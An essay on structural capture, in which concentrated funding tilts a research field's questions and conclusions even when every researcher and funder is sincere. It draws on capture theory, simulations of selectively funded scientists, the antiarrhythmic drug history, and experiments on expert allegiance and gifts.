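# How Funders Can Capture a Research Field When Everyone Is Sincere

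## What structural capture means and how the argument runs

Structural capture is a lasting tilt of a research field's questions or conclusions towards what its funders favour. It results from how money and people are arranged, and it can happen even when everyone is sincere, in the modest sense that they say what they believe and do not knowingly trade truth for money. The idea grew out of economists' work on regulators who end up serving the industries they oversee. Structural capture matters most in fields where a few donors or companies pay for most of the research.

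In a hypothetical country, the plane trees in the cities are dying and nobody knows why. About forty scientists work on the problem. Half suspect a fungus and work in laboratories, while the other half suspect dry, compacted soil and do their research in the streets. A rich retired microbiologist who loves trees sets up a foundation, which soon supplies four-fifths of the field's money. She asks the best scientists she knows for advice, and most of them are laboratory researchers, as she was. They like proposals with tight controls and results within two years, but soil studies take ten. Fifteen years later, the fungus researchers have trained most of the young scientists and edit the main journal, and a fair-minded referee sends back a long soil study because it lacks controls. A newcomer counts three hundred papers on the fungus and twenty on soil, and reasonably concludes that the fungus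 is probably to blame.

The newcomer may be right, but she has learned less about trees from her count than she thinks, because the count would have been much the same if the soil were killing them.

Funding can distort a field in two ways. Agenda steering means that money changes which questions researchers study, and it can happen even when every study is correct. Matt Lucky, writing in *ProMarket*, gives an example from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who describes research on genetically modified crops. Industry money produced extensive evidence that the crops are safe to eat, while studies of their ecological and social effects were neglected. Result bias means that studies of the same question reach different answers depending on who paid. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews of sugar and obesity, where authors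 with soda-industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link.

Agenda steering is much harder to detect than result bias. Anyone can check for result bias by comparing studies by sponsor, but the studies that would reveal agenda steering do not exist. Agenda steering can still mislead people about answers. Coca-Cola, for example, has paid for extensive research on sedentary lifestyles and obesity. The subject and the findings are real, but someone who reads a lot of this research may well think less about sugar.

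### Neighbouring ideas

Bribery and fraud both require somebody who knows what they are doing. An auditor could read every email at the tree foundation and find nothing to report. The allegiance effect, in which an expert's honest judgement shifts towards the side that hired them, is somewhat closer to the tree case, but it still involves money changing what a person thinks. In the tree case nobody has to change their mind, because the fungus people believed in the fungus before the first cheque arrived.

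The idea of structural capture derives from regulatory capture. Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, following the economist George Stigler, describes regulatory capture as what happens when an agency set up to serve the public ends up advancing the interests of the industry it regulates. The legal scholar James Kwak uses a stricter definition, taken from the volume on capture that contains his own chapter, which requires that the agency be diverted from serving the public through the "intent and action of the industry itself". The tree foundation has no such intent, and its founder would be upset to hear that the soil scientists had left the field. Structural capture doesn't require intent, so it covers more cases and is less of an accusation.

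Lawrence Lessig, also a legal scholar, has done the most to describe corruption without corrupt people. In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig (2013) compares a corrupted institution to a compass that still works but points the wrong way because a magnet is near it. He defines institutional corruption as an influence, legal and perhaps even ethical by current standards, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. The influence must also be "systemic and strategic", where "strategic" means that others use it to cause the deviation. A company that picks out sincere scientists because their views suit its sales meets that condition, but a sincere philanthropist does not, so Lessig's definition doesn't cover cases where the funder is as sincere as the researchers.

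Lessig's better-known term, "dependence corruption", comes from his work on the United States Congress. *What an Originalist Would Understand "Corruption" to Mean* (Lessig, 2014) argues that reformers who call Congress corrupt must say in what sense. His answer is that Congress was meant to depend on the voters but has come to depend on campaign funders as well, and bends towards them without anybody selling a vote. This idea is awkward to apply to research. The Constitution gives some guidance about whom Congress should depend on, but no comparable document does so for a research field, and Lessig holds that an institution without a purpose cannot be corrupt in his sense.

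Kwak's own contribution, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), is the idea of cultural capture, in which people adopt a group's outlook without being paid to, because they identify with its members, look up to them or know them socially. Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, so he sees her as one of his own group (identity). She earns several times what he does, so he is inclined to respect her views (status). Their children attend the same school, so he will see her again on Saturday (relationships). These ties make it easier for him to believe what she tells him about late fees on credit cards, even though they aren't evidence that she is right. Kwak also describes a real visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator told a bank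 executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive took him for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

Status works partly through deference, which means adopting another person's judgement because of their standing, without checking their reasons. Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. It becomes a problem when the standing came from something other than being right, such as receiving a large grant.

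Cultural capture changes the beliefs of people already in a field, while selection by funders determines who gets into it. A field could suffer from either one alone or from both at once.

### From regulators to economists

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, was mainly responsible for extending the capture argument from regulators to researchers. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) argues that economists explain the capture of regulators by ordinary incentives, while assuming that the regulators have good character. He asks why economists, who face the same incentives, should be immune.

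Zingales sets bribes aside because he thinks enforcing the law is enough to deal with them, and he considers the other ways regulators and economists can be captured. Regulators need information that only the industry has, and economists need company data, which can make their careers. Only the people a regulator oversees watch her closely, and an economist's natural audience outside the university is business and government. A regulator's skills earn the most in the industry she oversees, and economists whom executives like get consulting work and board seats more easily. Zingales describes a younger colleague who was able to run a field study with a payday lender because she had already written a very positive paper about payday loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, and Zingales says nobody in the story is "doing anything improper". But she could hardly have expected a second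 study if she had found something embarrassing and stressed it.

Capture does not require money. Zingales imagines an economist who cares only about being influential and has two plans for making banks safer. One works but costs the banks a great deal, and the other half works and costs them little. If she argues for the first, people will call her unrealistic and stop inviting her to conferences, but if she argues for the second, some version of it may become law with her name attached.

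His evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He collected the most downloaded papers on executive pay from a large online archive, kept 144 of them, and sorted them by whether they defended the level of pay or called it excessive. Papers in three top economics journals leaned towards defending it, but by his own count only three of the 144 had appeared in those journals, and two of the three defended pay levels. That is too few for his regression to show much. The comparison by employer rests on more papers. Those without a business-school author were about 11 percentage points less likely to defend pay levels and 12 points more likely to call them excessive. Both gaps are on the edge of statistical significance, and the second weakens once he accounts for a single prolific critic, the law professor Lucian Bebchuk.

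Zingales also used a survey of prominent economists. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the rest to reject the statement that the typical chief executive earns more than he or she contributes. The board members reported no greater confidence in their answers, which counts against the explanation that they know more about the subject. Zingales accepts that boards may instead invite economists who already think well of executives, but he argues that this makes little difference, since industry can count on sympathetic faculty either way.

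He is right about the direction of the field's conclusions, but the difference matters a lot for remedies. If board seats change minds, disclosing them or banning journal editors from holding them might help. But if boards pick sincere people who made up their minds long ago, disclosing their seats changes nothing.

### The argument in four premises

Selection of this kind is the core of the case for structural capture. Laid out in steps, it runs:

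1. Honest researchers differ in method and outlook, even when they study the same question.
2. Funders choose among them by their own judgement of what is promising.
3. The researchers they back publish more, train more students and referee more papers.
4. In time, the field's standard of good work comes from those researchers.

The conclusion is that the field drifts towards what its funders favour. When the funder is a company, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the process "industrial selection". The company chooses scientists from a varied pool because their perspectives suit it, then funds them without interfering in their work. Philosophers of science have built formal models in which such a process misleads a community of honest researchers, so the conclusion is at least possible. Whether it holds in an actual field depends on whether the four premises are true there, which has to be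 settled by evidence.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that honest researchers differ. Researchers can test this directly by giving many teams the same data and the same question and seeing how much their answers vary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe two cases from research involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. Company researchers looking for benefits to users' well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value (roughly, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) fell below 0.1. A collaboration looking for possible harms around the 2020 American election corrected for the number of things it was testing. It found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it. The collaboration declared this result not significant, though it would have been significant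 under the company researchers' threshold. Both choices are defensible, and correcting for many tests is good practice. A funder who favours researchers with one habit over the other can therefore change what the literature reports, even if all the researchers are honest.

The premise that funders rely on their own judgement is trivially true in one sense, because they ultimately have no one else's to use. It still has to be shown whether that judgement favours good work or applicants who agree with the funder. One test is to compare successful and rejected applicants of similar ability and see whether the successful ones agree more with the funder. The premise about careers can be tested by comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and counting their papers, students and editorships over the next ten or twenty years. If those who missed out find money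 elsewhere and do just as well, the argument fails at this step.

The argument depends most on the claim about standards, which is also the hardest to test. Researchers could send referees versions of the same study that differ only in method, or historians could examine whether a field's idea of good work changed after a dominant funder left. If the standard stayed the same, either it was a good standard or researchers had absorbed their training very deeply, and it would take further work to tell which.

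Besides the four premises, the argument requires funding concentration, meaning that one funder, or a few who think alike, control a large share of the field's money. If ten funders with different outlooks each favour their own kind of researcher, their preferences counteract one another and the field may end up healthier than before. Zingales makes the same point about lobbying, arguing that the biases would matter little if all interests had equal power to influence. The definition includes funders who think alike because ten foundations that take advice from the same dozen people are, for this purpose, one funder. Slow feedback also makes capture easier. If the foundation had been able to see within a year whether the trees recovered after treatment for the fungus, it would have learned something whatever its advisers preferred.

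### Funding what one believes

An obvious objection is that this only describes a community funding what it believes in, as communities normally do. The microbiologist thinks a fungus is killing the trees, so it would be odd for her to spend her money on theories she finds unlikely. Peer review also selects by judgement, and a funder who refused to judge would have no grounds for turning down astrologers.

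Kwak met the same difficulty in studying regulators. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators acting on their own view of the world. When readers asked how he could prove that cultural capture happens, Kwak (2016) replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that he conceded the problem completely, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

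One answer, put forward in 2026 in the debate over who pays for AI safety research, looks at what a field is able to find rather than at anyone's motives. On this view, funding what one believes in becomes capture when the field can no longer produce findings that threaten its funder, whether or not anyone is currently trying to produce them. Suppose a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are excellent and the evaluators scrupulous, something is still wrong if the institute could not survive reporting that a drug does not work.

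This is a good criterion because people can apply it without judging anyone's motives, and before any harm is done. It also allows a community to fund work based on its own beliefs, as long as the community keeps a way to find out if they are false.

A field with no findings adverse to its funder may be unable to produce them, or there may be nothing adverse to find. Because an unused capacity is hard to see, an observer has to rely on indirect signs: whether anyone with the right skills has a salary from another source, whether a critical paper could get through the field's own referees, and what happened to the last person who wrote one. A field's assurance that it doesn't need such findings because its funder is on the right side doesn't help, since a captured field and a free field with a good funder would both give it.

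The criterion is also narrower than structural capture, because it concerns only findings that threaten the funder, and much neglected work threatens nobody. Lucky reports a complaint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis that there is little evidence on how exercise affects patients with pre-diabetes or heart disease, while industry-sponsored scientists concentrate on questions about industry's products. Exercise studies can go unfunded even if no company fears them. A field could remain fully able to contradict its funder and still spend thirty years on the funder's favourite question. The capacity test works for conclusions, but agenda steering needs a separate test.

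If the funder is right and the fungus is killing the trees, the field may still be captured by the capacity test, because the people who could have shown otherwise have left. The field would have believed the same thing had it been false, so an outsider learns little from the experts' agreement, and a city deciding whether to dig up its pavements needs that agreement to be evidence. Calling the field captured does not settle what the foundation should do, because keeping soil scientists on the payroll costs money that could have gone to a cure. Lessig says his own definition makes no overall judgement, since a corrupting influence can do more good than harm, and the same holds for structural capture.

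Capture is harder to judge in a field that would not exist without its funder. If nobody studied plane trees before the foundation came, every laboratory and student depends on one source, so the field's capacity to contradict that source looks about as weak as it could be. Yet the foundation has displaced nothing, because without it there would be no soil or fungus studies either, and it seems ungracious to say that it diverted a field it created. It seems sensible to treat dependence and tilt as separate. The new field is fully dependent from its first day, which puts it at risk, but whether it has tilted depends on what one compares it with.

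### Skewed compared with what?

The baseline problem is that to call a field skewed, one must say what it would have studied or concluded otherwise. Kwak faces this problem in finance, where a charge of capture assumes that someone knows what the public interest required. He points out that the 2008 crisis does not by itself prove capture, because a reasonable gamble can turn out badly. In one of his examples, a federal regulator helped Citibank defeat a customer's challenge to its late fees, although twenty-five states backed the customer. Even there, one could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak asks instead why, among several plausible policies, the ones that suited the banks kept winning.

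Something similar is possible for research, but each available comparison has a weakness. One baseline is the field before the funder arrived, but fields change anyway, and researchers may turn to the fungus because somebody found it. Another is the same subject in another country, under other funders, but scientists read each other's journals, so a tilt can spread. A third option is to compare researchers in one field whom the dominant funder supports with those it does not, as Zingales did with business schools and other departments. His comparison shows that the two groups differ, but not which is nearer the truth about executive pay, and it will miss any lean that the whole profession shares.

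A lottery would come closer to providing a baseline. Lucky reports that Pamuk has suggested the National Academy of Sciences give out a small number of grants at random. The proposal is meant to widen the range of research, but it would also show what scientists do with money when nobody has picked them for it. The baseline would still cover only people who apply, so it would miss a soil scientist who gave up on plane trees ten years ago.

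## Formal models of honest scientists under selective funding

Funders choose which scientists to support, but they also pay, praise and socialise with them, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of these changed a field's conclusions. In a computer simulation, a modeller can isolate the effect of the choosing by leaving out everything else, including any way to bribe or flatter the scientists.

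### Zollman's network

Most simulations of this kind extend a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, building on earlier work in economics. A group of scientists faces two options, such as two treatments for the same illness. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the scientists don't know. The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist picks the option she currently thinks is better.
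2. She tries it a number of times and counts the successes.
3. She shares her count with the scientists she is connected to, and sees theirs.
4. She updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new evidence.

Suppose a doctor knows that a new treatment cures either 55 or 45 per cent of patients, and thinks the two equally likely. She treats ten people and seven recover, so by Bayes' rule her confidence in the higher figure rises from 50 to 69 per cent. If a colleague then reports four recoveries out of ten, her confidence falls to 60 per cent.

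The scientists in Zollman's model never try the option they think is worse just to learn more about it, so honest people can get stuck on the wrong one. If the better treatment has an unlucky run and everyone hears about it, they all drop it and gather no more evidence about it. Zollman found that groups often did better when their members shared less, because someone who had missed the bad news kept using the treatment long enough to find out that the bad run was a fluke. A community can therefore settle on the wrong answer without a funder, which leaves open how much a funder adds to the problem.

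### The heart drugs

The most relevant extension came out of a disaster in cardiology. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how doctors came to prescribe drugs against irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so it seemed that suppressing them with drugs would prevent heart attacks.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and could threaten a patient's survival, and that most people with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful, and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. A regular heartbeat is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about. It could be measured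 within days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies seeking academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers convened a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate their drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker said it was "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented cardiac deaths. Another said Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. People who disagreed attended but were not on the programme. During the early 1980s, heart rhythm became the default measure, even among researchers with no company money. Morganroth and others like him wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels.

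Then, in 1989, a large randomised trial that measured deaths reported that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and greatly increased patients' chances of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did this without corrupting anyone. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1978, before he worked with industry, as he did in 1986, and several industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs. Winkle's case fits their argument less well. He found a potentially deadly side effect and began much more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner rightly treat this as selection, but it also gave any other cardiologist with a contract who heard about it a reason to avoid that question. They accept that there were conflicts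 of interest and argue only that these were not the main cause. We can't tell from the history whether they are right, because selection and temptation were both at work. The simulation is meant to show that selection alone could have produced the same result.

### Adding a company

Holman and Bruner make three changes to Zollman's model. First, scientists differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials per round at the start. Second, they differ in method, so each scientist has her own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true rate. For example, a scientist who measures heart rhythm might honestly record more successes for a drug than one who counts deaths. The width of the curve represents the variety of methods in the field.

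The last change is turnover. Now and then a newcomer replaces one of the scientists. She starts with random opinions but learns her method from one of the remaining scientists. Each one's chance of training her equals their share of the group's combined output, so a scientist who does twice as many trials is twice as likely to train her. Biologists use the same rule to study how a trait spreads through a small population.

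In the simulations, twenty scientists compare giving no drug, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, with giving a drug that succeeds 45 per cent of the time. A company funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. Each funded scientist can run 20 or 100 extra trials per round, and the company asks for nothing in return. Because the drug has to appear to succeed only more than 48 per cent of the time, the company also funds some scientists whose own results will tend to show that patients are better off without it.

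Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to reach the right answer, and more funding reduced the chance further. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had no effect because it couldn't favor some scientists over others based on their methods.

Variety of method did harm even without the company, and in many runs every scientist ended up choosing the drug. This is awkward, because philosophers usually recommend variety as a protection against bias. The harm arises partly because Holman and Bruner's simulated scientists take every colleague's figures at face value, so a misleading method counts for as much as a sound one. Real cardiologists did argue about how heart rhythm related to survival, and a field that could settle such arguments on their merits would be safer than the simulated one. But an important part of that argument took place at a conference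 the manufacturers had organised.

### The arithmetic with a hundred groups

In a made-up example of how the effect builds up, a hundred research groups each produce ten studies of a drug. Fifty groups use a method that favours the drug in 60 per cent of studies, and the other fifty use one that favours it in 40 per cent. Overall, 50 per cent of the thousand studies favour the drug.

A funder who likes the first method now triples the output of the groups that use it. Those groups produce 1,500 studies, of which 900 are favourable, while the others still produce 500, of which 200 are favourable. The favourable share rises to 55 per cent. A generation later, new groups have formed in proportion to output, so 75 groups use the first method and 25 use the second. If the funding continues, 1,450 of 2,500 studies (58 per cent) are favourable, even though nobody has altered a result.

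If the funder loses interest at that point and every group goes back to ten studies, the share falls only to 55 per cent and stays there, because the groups that would have balanced it no longer exist. The share can never rise above 60 per cent, however much the funder spends, because selection can only spread a view that somebody in the field already holds.

The example does not establish which method is right. If the drug works well, the groups with the 60 per cent method may be nearer the truth, in which case the funder has improved the literature.

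### Why grants for merit can make it worse

Holman and Bruner test an obvious remedy, public money, and find that it makes the community less reliable. Their public agency funds the most productive scientists, meaning anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. At the start, half of the scientists can be expected to pass this bar unaided, but with twenty extra trials from the company, anyone who began above 55 passes, which is about nine in ten. The agency believes it is rewarding hard work, but it is partly giving more money to scientists the company already funds. Something similar happened in cardiology, where many industry-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

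The same thing happens among the hundred groups. Suppose the funder has tripled the first half's output, and an agency can then pay for 500 more studies. If the agency gives ten to every group that already produces more than twenty, all 500 go to the first half, and the favourable share rises from 55 to 56 per cent. If it ignores the studies the funder paid for, all the groups look equally productive, so it gives each of them five, and the share falls to 54 per cent.

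Holman and Bruner tested that second policy too, and it significantly improved the community's chances of finding the truth. It would be unpopular because some of the scientists' published work would not count. It also requires the agency to know who funded which work. An agency might instead judge the work by reading it closely rather than by measuring output. That would help if its reviewers had learned their standards elsewhere, but in a field that one funder has shaped for a generation, most reviewers will have learned them within the field.

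### A company that has to learn

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start exactly how biased each scientist's method is. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that nobody has such information, not even the scientist, and suspect that this assumption produces the result. In their model, the company starts without this information and keeps a running score for each of a hundred scientists. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again when she reports a result it likes, and less likely when she reports one it doesn't. It learns nothing about the scientists it doesn't fund. This is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train software to play games.

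The modelers expected the bias to weaken, but it didn't. When the company was the only funder, the scientists drifted away from the correct hypothesis, and if their methods varied enough, the whole field could settle on the wrong one. When a second funder chose scientists at random, the methods had to vary more before the company could sway the field. Even so, the scientists took longer to agree on the correct hypothesis than under random funding alone, and in some runs they never did.

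Nobody in this model retires or trains a student, and each scientist's method stays the same throughout. So the funder's choice of who gets to do studies is enough to produce the effect, without the premise about careers and training that Holman and Bruner's version relies on heavily.

The model makes extreme assumptions about money. Only funded scientists produce results, so a company that is the only funder controls the entire literature. Each funder can also support as many scientists as it likes, so the random funder is as rich as the company, and the simulations don't show whether a small funding lottery would help much. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto want more modelling before anyone commits to random funding.

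The company also has to experiment, so it acts at random half the time. If it stuck with its early favourites, it would end up backing people who were merely lucky in their first few results, and would fail to steer the field.

### Real results, selectively shared

A funder can also leave the scientists alone and influence only what outsiders hear about their work. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, which the tobacco industry used. It adds policymakers, who do no research and initially doubt the better of two options, and a propagandist, who each round shows them only the scientists' results that favour the worse one. Every result is genuine, but in many runs the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain that the worse option was better.

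The propagandist relies on studies that favour the worse treatment by chance. If the better treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the alternative 50, about a quarter of ten-patient studies will show the better one succeeding in fewer than half of cases. With a hundred patients the figure is about 13 per cent, and with a thousand it is less than one in a thousand. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly found that large studies, large differences between the options and consulting more scientists all protect policymakers. Having more scientists in the field does not necessarily help. A policymaker who listens to five scientists learns no more from them when the field has fifty than when it has ten, but the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

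They sum up the contest in an equation. On average, a policymaker's confidence in the truth after a round is

*B*(t+1) = *Y*P × *Y*S × *B*(t)

where *B*(t) is her confidence before it, *Y*S is the scientists' pull and is always above 1, and *Y*P is the propagandist's pull and is always below 1. If the product of the two is below 1, she drifts towards the false belief for as long as the scientists keep debating. A long and careful debate, which helps Zollman's scientists to avoid mistakes, can therefore hurt the people who are waiting for the answer.

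When the propagandist pays for its own studies, it does best to make them tiny. With money for a thousand patients, it could run a thousand one-patient studies and publish only the failures, making the better treatment appear never to work.

The version of the model most relevant to sincere funders has no propagandist. Instead, policymakers rely on a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in each round. The policymakers' beliefs were at best as accurate as when the journalist picked two results at random, and often much less accurate. They still moved towards the truth, but more slowly. Weatherall and colleagues suspect that university teachers and people who write review articles may do something similar, since what they choose to cover depends on what they already believe.

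These simulations model the beliefs of people outside a field, but selective funding and selective sharing can reinforce each other. A funder who selects sympathetic researchers increases the supply of favourable results, which gives anyone who wants to share such results more to choose from.

### A central funder with no favourite answer

Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017) models a funder that wants the most important discoveries it can get. The funder has nothing to sell and no opinion about which theory is true.

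Avin represents a research topic as a map. Each square is a possible project, its height is how important the project's findings would be, and neighbouring squares are similar projects. Grants last two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist tries to move to the highest neighbouring square and competes for new funding with newcomers from random places on the map. A single body awards all the grants over fifty simulated years.

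Under peer review, reviewers reject any project more than two squares from past or current work, because they can't judge it, and fund the highest of the rest. Avin chose this distance partly because of a study of real reviewers, whose scores dropped sharply when more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. His simulated reviewers are otherwise ideal, since they pool everything the community knows and never misjudge a project they can see.

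On maps of at least 100 by 100 squares, a grant lottery produced considerably more important findings than peer review did. Reviewers kept sending scientists back to areas near earlier successes, where the best projects were already finished, and left important projects elsewhere unexplored. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that on small maps, decisions based on past results did slightly better than chance. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares, and a mixed system that gave out half the money by each method still beat peer review when they could see four or five.

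Some of this follows from how the model is set up. All of Avin's scientists are equally able, so a lottery never funds an incompetent one. In most of his simulations, a major discovery also creates a new hill at a random point on the map, which benefits any scientist who is nearby, and Avin acknowledges that this favours diversity. A later paper, *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, says the mixed system's success may be expected, since one half suits established topics and the other suits undiscovered ones. Avin doesn't think a single idealised model should directly shape policy.

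Even so, a funder with good motives and excellent judgement steers this field's agenda badly, only because it judges new projects by how similar they are to old ones. The founder of the plane-tree foundation has the same problem, and she also favours a particular theory.

### How far to trust a simulation

Holman and Bruner's simulation shows that industry money can bias a field without corrupting any researcher. Conflict-of-interest declarations and ethics training may therefore miss something, since they are based on the plausible idea that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting researchers. A post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of idealised models, presents the simulation as showing that this idea is false. That goes slightly too far, because the simulation doesn't show that researchers are not being corrupted, and industry may well bias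 science in both ways.

Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for their own work. They say it gives "how-potentially" information, meaning that the model is realistic enough to describe processes that could actually occur, and that, combined with the historical record, it supports a claim about causes. This seems fair for tobacco, where the documents exist, but a simulation without such evidence does not show that a particular field has been captured.

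Simulations can also show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. For example, Zollman advises scientists to communicate less, but Weatherall and colleagues report that this advice holds only when the better option is hard to identify, and that scientists are better off closely connected when an industry is trying to sway them. A real community seldom knows which of these situations it is in. The finding that a funder can mislead an honest field has held up better, since it holds both when the company knows everything and when it starts out knowing nothing. But in both versions the scientists trust one another's figures completely, and I'd expect the effect to shrink if they didn't.

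Simulations cannot establish how often any of this happens, which has to be measured empirically. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes the extent of industry influence on social media research as poorly characterised, and sets out to measure how selectively firms invest in particular researchers.

### If the funder is sincere

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company is just a rule that compares a number with a threshold and allocates extra trials. A foundation that believed in the drug, and honestly thought that scientists who found it effective were the better scientists, would follow the same rule and have the same effect on the field.

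However, Holman and Bruner assume that the conclusion the company wants is false, and there is no reason to assume the same about the conclusion a foundation favours. If the drug worked, the foundation's money would help the field discover this sooner. When a sincere funder selects whom to fund, its judgement gains influence over the field, so the harm depends on how good that judgement is.

The 2023 model is harder to apply to sincere funders. Its company holds every unwelcome result against the scientist who reported it. A sincere funder would do this only if she took such results as a sign of careless work, which some people do. Selective sharing needs no bad intent, since a foundation that circulates the studies it finds most convincing filters the evidence much as the propagandist does. Avin's result applies unchanged, but it concerns only which questions scientists study, and nobody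 in his model reaches a false conclusion. Steering an agenda therefore requires much less than producing wrong answers, since one dominant funder with a limited view of the field is enough.

A sincere funder has one advantage over a company, because she can change her mind. None of these simulations includes a funder who does so, and it isn't obvious how much it would help, because her evidence would come from the literature her funding has shaped. In the example of the hundred groups, the literature is evenly split between the two sides at first. A generation later, 58 per cent of studies would agree with her, and she would become more confident unless she remembered which groups she had funded.

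## Experiments on payment, allegiance and social influence

Real scientists can feel grateful to a funder or want to agree with their colleagues. These simulations leave out such pressures, but experimenters have tried to measure them one at a time.

### Experts and the side that hired them

Prosecutors and defence lawyers look for psychologists who are likely to support their case. If the prosecution's expert then rates an offender as more dangerous than the defence's expert does, nobody can tell whether working for the prosecution influenced her rating or whether she was hired because of views she already held. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem. He recruited more than a hundred practising experts by offering them free training, then deceived them about whom they were working for.

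For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files (four in all, according to Big Think). Some believed that the prosecution had hired them, and the others believed that the defence had. They all scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments.

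Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The largest *d* was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average prosecution expert rated the offender as riskier than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did. Murrie and colleagues claim an allegiance effect only among "some" experts.

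In Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013), Murrie says that most of these experts really do try to be objective, and he doesn't think they are hired guns. He and his co-author Marcus Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see the bias as their own. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, told the magazine that his profession has an uncanny ability to say "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

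The two groups in the experiment diverged, but we can't tell from comparing them whether one side moved or both did. Courts are also an unusual setting. An expert there knows which side she is on and that the other side can hire someone to answer her. A scientist with a grant from the plane-tree foundation has no official side and would have to work out what her funder hopes to hear. I therefore expect the effect to carry over best to fields where everybody knows what the main funder believes.

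### Small gifts

Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2017) studied whether a small gift makes people favour the giver when somebody else bears the cost. Its laboratory experiment had 740 participants, according to the American Economic Association's summary. The gift carried no useful information and recipients had no financial incentive to return the favour, which removed the two ordinary reasons for favouring a giver. Participants still strongly favoured the giver, even though they understood what the giver wanted.

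A 2012 version of *You Owe Me* adds that the effect was particularly strong when a third party bore the cost. This would be strange if gratitude were just a form of generosity, because a generous person would care about the third party too. Malmendier and Schmidt's explanation is that a gift makes the recipient take the giver's interests into account, but not the third party's.

The participants were doing favours, and nobody asked them what they believed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a dinner or a conference trip changes a researcher's conclusions. It is more relevant to whom she invites to speak, whose paper she referees kindly and whom she hires, all of which can come at a third person's expense. The behaviour is also only borderline sincere, because someone who knows why she received a gift and repays it with other people's money is close to making a deliberate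 trade.

Malmendier and Schmidt also report, in their 2012 working paper, that withholding the gift provoked a strong negative response. Researchers whom a funder has passed over may therefore judge it too harshly, so they are not a neutral comparison group for its grantees. The paper reports that disclosing the gift and limiting its size did not reduce its effect. This counts against the hope that disclosure keeps recipients honest, but readers who are told who paid for a study can still allow for it themselves.

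### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Selection by funders can work without gifts or loyalties, but only if honest researchers differ. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke tested how much they differ by giving 158 researchers in 71 teams the same data and the same hypothesis. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and the data came from an international survey of attitudes to what governments should provide. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then analysed the data in its own way.

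The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models between them, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams got the same set of numbers. Such differences can arise when, for example, one team measures immigration by the share of people born abroad and another by the number who arrive each year, both of which are reasonable measures.

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Breznau, one of the organisers, later reanalysed the data with Borjas and disagreed with that conclusion (Borjas and Breznau, 2026, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*). The original analysis had held the teams' design choices constant, which hides any influence that a team's politics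 has on its results through those choices.

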